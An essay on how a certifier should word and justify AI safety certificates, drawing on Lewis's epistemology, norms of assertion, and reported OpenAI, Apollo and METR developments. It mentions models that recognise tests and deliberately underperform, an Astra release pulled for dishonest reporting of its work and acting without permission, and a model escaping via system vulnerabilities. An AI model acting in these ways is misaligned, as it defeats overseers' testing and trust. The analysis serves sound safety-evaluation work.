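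The regulator should decide what a result permits, such as a trial or a general release, because that is a decision about how much risk the public should bear. It should also say early what it will accept. Hanks and colleagues note that the sponsor chooses the SSHAC level and pays for the study, but they recommend that the sponsor choose the level with the regulator. The 2012 guidance warns that, even then, following the process at the higher levels doesn't guarantee acceptance.

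The people exposed to the risk have the least influence in the SSHAC process. People who live near a nuclear plant might attend as observers, but none of the main roles is meant for them. They may not be able to judge a ground-motion model, and many couldn't take part for four years. But for AI, a customer's staff may know better than any specialist how often people grant unnecessary permissions. These staff should be able to propose variants and say which harms matter to them.

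Letting every critic block a certificate by adding a variant would be a mistake. Suppose 20 critics each add one, and the model has an independent 10% chance of failing each variant because the test is faulty. The chance of at least one such failure is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, even if the model is safe. A determined critic could block any imperfect system, since none performs well under every possible alteration of its tasks.

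A fairer rule would make it easy to add a variant to the wider list and harder to add one to the primary list. Anyone could add a variant to the wider list by describing it well enough to test, explaining how it could lead to harm, and defending it under their own name. The developer would have to test it or give one of the accepted grounds for exclusion. The outside reviewer would then decide whether it belongs on the primary list and publish the reasons. This rule would still exclude some real threats that nobody can yet describe clearly, so critics should be able to resubmit a variant when they have better evidence.

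Under this rule, mistaken access belongs on the company's primary list. The critic has a testable variant and a survey showing that customers make the mistake, and the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case considered a similar threat moderately plausible. The company's only objection is that the mistake would be the customer's fault, which doesn't affect whether harm could happen. The claim therefore fails for the updated release. The company could exclude that release from the claim, or change the software so that no customer can grant more than three unnecessary permissions, then ask the certifier to test whether the limit works.

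## When the result may be asserted, and in what words

Suppose the invented company excludes the updated release. Its claim then covers only the standard and smaller releases, which account for 20 of the 30 variants, and the model stayed under 1% in all 20. The certifier now has to decide whether she can sign the claim, and how it should be worded.

In general, a certifier's argument for signing has three premises:

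1. The claim is true in every listed variant outside the exception set.
2. She may properly ignore the exceptions.
3. The list contains the real situation.

From these she concludes that she may assert the claim. But there are two gaps in the argument. Thousands of people will use the model in different ways, so "the real situation" is a whole set of variants, $W$. Let $V$ be the list and $E$ the exception set. The first premise makes the claim true throughout $V \setminus E$, and the third puts $W$ inside $V$. The claim is then certain to be true wherever people use the model only if

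$$W \cap E = \emptyset,$$

which means that none of the exceptions ever occurs in practice. Whether the second premise guarantees this depends on what "properly" means. The certifier also needs a rule that takes her from "the claim is true" to "I may assert it".

### Testing the narrower claim again

The first premise is about truth, but the certifier has only test results. The company has since changed the plan that produced them, dropping the updated release after seeing it fail. If the certifier was ready to drop whichever of the three versions failed, the risk of a false certificate could be as high as 15%.

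She can bring this back to 5% by fixing the list of 20 variants and testing them again from scratch. That takes 473 attempts per variant, or 9,460 in total, with at most one failure allowed per variant. If graders score the new runs under the critics' broader definition of completing the task and all 20 variants pass, the claim also holds under the company's narrower definition.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that OpenAI's framework treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better prompts or tools may later get more out of the same model. The certifier can therefore assert the first premise only for the methods she used.

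### Lewis's rules for ignoring possibilities

The second premise depends on a question philosophers have asked about knowledge in general. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, starts from a puzzle. It sounds wrong to say that someone knows something but might be mistaken about it. Yet hardly anyone can rule out every far-fetched way of being mistaken, so we seem to know almost nothing.

Lewis's solution is that "every" usually has a limited range. Someone in a pub who says every glass is empty is ignoring the glasses outside it. In the same way, a person knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Philosophers call the possibilities she has to eliminate the relevant alternatives. Lewis gives rules for identifying them, and each rule has a counterpart in certification.

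| Lewis's rule | What it requires or permits | What it means for a certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | Nobody may ignore what is really the case | A variant that occurs in practice can't be an exception |
| Belief | Nobody may ignore a possibility that they find, or ought to find, likely enough | Good evidence for a threat puts it on the list |
| Resemblance | If we can't ignore one possibility, we can't ignore others that are strikingly similar | If one customer's fine-tuned model fails, similar ones count too |
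| Reliability and method | We may assume that our senses, memory and informants are working and that samples are representative, until we have reason to doubt it | She may trust her test logs until something suggests a fault |
| Conservatism | We may usually ignore what everyone around us ignores | Industry habit is a starting point, but evidence can override it |
| Attention | We aren't ignoring a possibility if we are paying attention to it | Naming an exception stops people from ignoring it |

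The Rule of Actuality closes the first gap in the certifier's argument. Under this rule, nobody may ignore what is actually the case, so the exceptions she properly ignores never occur in practice. But she may be unable to tell which variants she can properly ignore. Lewis accepts this, since his rule concerns whether a person succeeds in knowing, however hard she tried. With thousands of customers, a variant that seems far-fetched to the certifier may be routine for one of them.

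The Rule of Belief gets stricter as the stakes rise. Lewis gives the example of a jury, which may convict only if it has excluded every reasonable doubt. The jurors may still ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but they would have to consider it if the victim's mortal enemy were the world's greatest dog trainer. Likewise, a certifier may ignore very few variants when the task is dangerous, and one piece of evidence can be enough to require considering a strange variant that was previously ignored.

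The Rule of Resemblance makes it hard to justify exceptions based on low probability. According to Lewis, a ticket holder doesn't know that he will lose a fair lottery, however many tickets there are, because one ticket will win and his resembles it in every way that matters. Similarly, suppose one of a company's 2,000 customer accounts is vulnerable to takeover, and nobody knows which. Each account is very probably safe, but the certifier doesn't know that any particular account is safe. The low probability can justify accepting the risk to a customer, but the certifier should then state the risk instead of asserting that the customer is safe.

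### When a critic has raised the possibility

An obvious objection to the Rule of Attention is that once a critic has seriously raised a possibility, nobody in the discussion can be properly ignoring it, because nobody is ignoring it at all. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, describe the result as knowledge that evaporates as soon as sceptical doubts become relevant.

This is especially awkward for the named-exception rule. A certifier has to publish her exceptions so that others can check them, but everyone who reads the list then pays attention to them. On Lewis's account, the second premise is therefore false for every exception she publishes.

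Lewis says that a philosopher who accepts that knowledge can be fallible would change "possibilities that we are properly ignoring" to "possibilities we could properly have ignored", so that merely attending to a possibility makes no difference to what we know. Lewis considers the disagreement a standoff, because he wants to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible and his opponent thinks they can be resisted. A certifier has a practical reason to prefer the opponent's version, because under the Rule of Attention a critic could take away her knowledge just by mentioning the trained dog.

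The critic of the invented company, though, backed up the threat he mentioned with a survey showing that customers often grant unnecessary permissions. The survey raised how likely the certifier ought to think the threat was, so the Rule of Belief applied, and the variant counted whichever version of the definition she used. A certifier can drop a threat if the evidence for it turns out to be wrong. Lewis imagines someone who suspects the butler because he has a criminal record, then learns that the record belonged to the previous butler. The others can then go back to ignoring the possibility that the butler did it.

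Lewis also says that jurors should care more about how strongly to believe in the accused's guilt, and whether to convict, than about whether they can truly be said to know. The same is true of a certifier deciding whether to sign.

On his account, whether it's true to say that someone knows something depends on what the people in the conversation are ignoring. The company's managers might truly say that the certifier knows the claim is true, while her critics truly say that she doesn't, even though her evidence is the same. Strangers who read the certificate may be ignoring different things, so she has to state its limits.

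She can avoid most of these problems by stating the exclusions in the claim. If the certificate covers only the standard and smaller releases, she makes no claim about the updated release, so neither she nor the reader has to ignore it.

### What agreement between variants shows

OpenAI had trouble with the third premise in July 2026. When employees tried out a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. The old tests could have given correct results for every situation they covered and still have missed these failures.

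If a claim holds in 20 variants, a certifier might hope that it also holds in a variant missing from her list. The biologist Richard Levins made a similar argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He thought that no model of nature could be general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should build several that simplify in different ways. If these models agree on a result, it probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

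Orzack and Sober criticised this in their 1993 assessment of Levins's paper. If we know that one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether one of them is true, it's unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything. The models may also agree because they share an assumption. So agreement between variants can't replace the third premise, because the inference from agreement to truth already assumes it.

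Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives agreement a more modest role. A new test adds support if it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. Testing more kinds of pollen couldn't rule out that the particles moved because they were alive. Brown ruled this out by observing the same motion in powdered rock.

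Suppose the certifier thinks there are three possible explanations for the company's clean results: the model can't do the task (60% likely), the filter detects the style of the test prompts (30%), or the model detects that it's being tested and deliberately underperforms (10%). All three predict clean results from another thousand prompts in the same style, so running those prompts would leave the probabilities unchanged. If she turns the filter off and the results stay clean, she can rule out the second explanation, and the probability of the first rises to 60/70, or about 86%.

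If the model completes the task with the filter off, the claim may still be true, because it's about the model with its safeguards on. But the evaluator then knows how much the claim depends on the filter, and should test the filter with prompts in other styles.

Only tests that the model can't distinguish from real use would be evidence against the third explanation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI, in its September 2026 guidelines, asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for this.

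A certifier can use Schupbach's approach to choose which test to run next without a complete list of rival explanations, but the approach deals only with explanations that somebody has thought of. She can't establish the third premise for every user, so she should state it as a condition that users can check for themselves.

### Knowledge, justified belief and indefeasibility

The last step of the argument needs a norm of assertion, a rule about when a person may assert something. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. This rule would explain why we can challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and why it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". It would also explain why we shouldn't tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost just because the odds are against it.

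Other philosophers require only good reasons for an assertion. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that people may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, even if they don't believe it. Her example is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. A certifier with a bad feeling about a model but no evidence against it would be in a similar position.

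Assurance 2.0 sets a third standard, which its developers call indefeasibility. The justification for a claim must leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. "Credible" works much like "properly" in Lewis's definition, because it lets reviewers ignore the trained dog.

The three standards give different results in a version of the stopped-clock example, which Lewis also uses. Suppose the certifier reads a dashboard that shows no successful attacks in the past month. There were none, but the dashboard lost its connection weeks ago and would have shown zero anyway. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, so she may assert it under Lackey's norm. Williamson's norm forbids this because she doesn't know it. Under the indefeasibility standard, the broken connection is a doubt that would change her conclusion, and a reviewer could have discovered it by asking when the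 dashboard last recorded an attack.

Indefeasibility is the best of the three for deciding whether to issue a certificate, because other people can check how well she looked for doubts. OpenAI's September guidelines include such a search. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors also get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

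Even an indefeasible case may be wrong, because nobody can list doubts that no one has thought of. Williamson's norm is then useful for deciding when to withdraw a certificate. If the claim is false, the certifier should stop asserting it, even if she did everything right. Lackey's norm is better for deciding whether to blame her, since she may have had excellent evidence for a claim that turned out to be false.

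All three standards are easier to meet with a weaker claim. The certifier may not know that the model is safe, but she can know that it passed specified tests under specified conditions. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for developers in their work on confidence in safety cases. A company can have relatively little confidence in the claim that its system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in the claim that the chance of damage above a certain amount is below a stated limit.

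### Four forms of words

A certifier can word her result in four ways.

| Form | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "The model completes the task in under 1% of attempts." | The claim holds in every variant, and she has a good argument that none is missing |
| Conditional | "In the two named releases, under the listed conditions, the model completes the task in under 1% of attempts." | Readers can check whether the conditions apply to them |
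| Graded | "A model that broke the 1% limit would pass these tests at most 5% of the time." | The evidence leaves some doubt that she can measure |
| Withheld | "We do not certify the updated release, because it failed one of the tests." | The claim failed, or nobody could test it |

Unconditional claims about AI safety are hard to defend. Barrett and colleagues analyse a template for cybersecurity safety cases that includes the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". This claim covers every attack that nobody has invented yet. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for the claim but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough.

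An unconditional warning is easier to justify, because a single reproducible failure is enough to support it.

Some developers' documents already use conditional wording. According to Samadi, the system card (the report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives success rates for prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing, with and without safeguards. Readers can find the condition closest to their own use and see how much of the protection comes from the safeguards, which they couldn't tell from a single figure. The September guidelines are conditional in scope. The Indian Express notes that they cover only training by reinforcement learning, so a safety case that met them would not settle whether to release the model.

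Graded wording can be as short as one adverb. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion and reported that its abilities "marginally" crossed the threshold. The rating combined results for text, which crossed the threshold by a small margin, and voice, which stayed in the low category. Samadi observes that readers are more likely to remember the category than the qualification, which is a good reason to put both in the same sentence.

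OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show both the value of a graded claim and its main weakness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels. High capability can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability can open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, while Critical capability also requires them during development.

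Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. In Lewis's terms, its evidence had not eliminated a relevant possibility. OpenAI didn't wait for proof before acting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all Astra use involving tools. Staff who receive a likely alert about a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. On 1 September, Axios reported that OpenAI had named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

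"Cannot rule out" was a sensible basis for precautions, because waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. But the phrase is compatible with a 2% or a 98% probability that the model is Critical, and with careful testing or none. A developer who uses it should also describe what the tests would have detected and what result would settle the question.

Numbers can be misleading too. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety claim to a weather forecaster's record. If 5% of the days she forecasts as sunny turn out not to be, she can be 95% confident in her next forecast of sun. The invented certifier's 5% limits the share of unsafe models that pass, not the share of passing models that are unsafe.

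Suppose unsafe models pass 5% of the time and safe ones pass 90% of the time. If one in ten submitted models is unsafe, about 0.6% of those that pass are unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, a third of those that pass are unsafe. The certifier usually doesn't know what share of submitted models are unsafe, so she shouldn't write "we are 95% sure the model is safe".

A **withheld** claim should come with a reason, so that readers can tell whether the model failed a test or couldn't be tested. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the first case. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to use the same base model in later versions.

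In August, by contrast, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller ones. The question was still open, and a certifier could have asserted nothing about the larger run.

Outside reviewers can also withhold part of a judgement. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed in November 2026 to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that they haven't attempted subversion during internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's promise to publish the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. A certificate could use the same rule.

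### Does a condition only move the dispute?

A critic could object that a conditional claim doesn't settle anything, because the parties will argue about whether the conditions hold instead of whether the model is safe. In the extreme case, a company could make its claim impossible to disprove by saying that its model is safe "when used responsibly" and blaming any accident on irresponsible use.

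A written condition shows customers what is in dispute. When a company just calls a model safe, a customer can't tell that the claim leaves out mistaken access. If the certificate sets a limit of six unnecessary permissions, the customer can check whether his own set-up exceeds it.

But this reply works only for conditions that readers can check, and some official proposals set conditions that they can't. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan from OpenAI's leaders under which companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Its published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist also acknowledges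 that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether a model had reached such a limit.

A condition should be something the reader can check before relying on the claim, and it shouldn't depend on whether harm occurs. "The filter is on" qualifies if customers can see the setting, but "nobody misuses the model" doesn't. Some disputes will remain, such as whether six permissions is a realistic limit, but the parties can investigate that with a survey.

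### The certificate for the invented company

The certifier can now sign a claim that is conditional and graded. She has retested all 20 variants and needs no exceptions among them. She doesn't have to assume that her list contains every real situation, because each customer can compare it with his own. The certificate could read as follows.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In each of the 20 variants listed in the annex, the standard release and the smaller release complete the named task in under 1% of attempts. We count an attempt as completing the task if the model does at least the hardest step. One attempt is a whole attack, including retries. |
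| Strength of the evidence | We made 9,460 new attempts, 473 in each variant, and allowed at most one failure per variant. If the true rate were 1% or more in any variant, the two releases would have passed at most 5% of the time. |
| Models | The annex gives a cryptographic hash of each release's weights and the version of its filter. |
| Conditions | The filter is on. The model has only the listed tools and runs for no more steps than we tested. Nobody has given it more than six permissions that its task doesn't need. |
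| Threats | A novice, an expert, an organised group, a customer's employee, an outsider who plants instructions, and an honest employee who grants too much access. |
| Exceptions | None among the 20 variants. |
| Releases we do not certify | The updated release and any model that a customer has fine-tuned. Both failed tests. |
| Result on the wider list | Across all four releases there are 40 variants. Counting only complete runs, the claim was true in 34 and false in four, and we did not test two. The updated release failed with mistaken access. The fine-tuned release failed against the expert, the organised group and the customer's employee. All four failures were in the strongest set-up. |
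| Open doubts | The model may have recognised some tests. Our list may lack a threat that nobody has described. |
| We will withdraw the certificate if | Anyone shows a rate of 1% or more in a listed variant, or the company changes a certified release's weights, weakens its filter, or gives it new tools or longer runs. |
| We will suspend it and investigate if | There is a serious incident or near miss, a critic describes a credible new threat, we find a fault in our scoring or records, or the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. |
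| Expiry | Six months from the date of signing. |
| Responsibility | The named certifier, who can withdraw the certificate without the company's consent. |

The wider list includes the entry because customers might otherwise assume that the updated release is at least as safe as the one it replaced. The entry also shows critics that the original claim failed, and where. The two untested variants involve the fine-tuned release with mistaken access. They don't affect the certified claim, but omitting them would make the wider list look complete.

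The company may still want to advertise its model as "certified safe". The certifier should forbid this in her contract and allow the company to quote the claim only with the conditions and the names of the two releases.

She also needs a way to learn of events that would end the certificate. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers keep a safety case up to date until a system goes out of use, and warn against "paper safety", where a document only rubber-stamps a decision. The September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, require a plan to immediately pause all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case.

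Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted its paused training on 1 October, after adding safeguards. Later that month, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A certifier who had signed on 1 October would have had to suspend her certificate until she knew whether a model could use any of them to escape.
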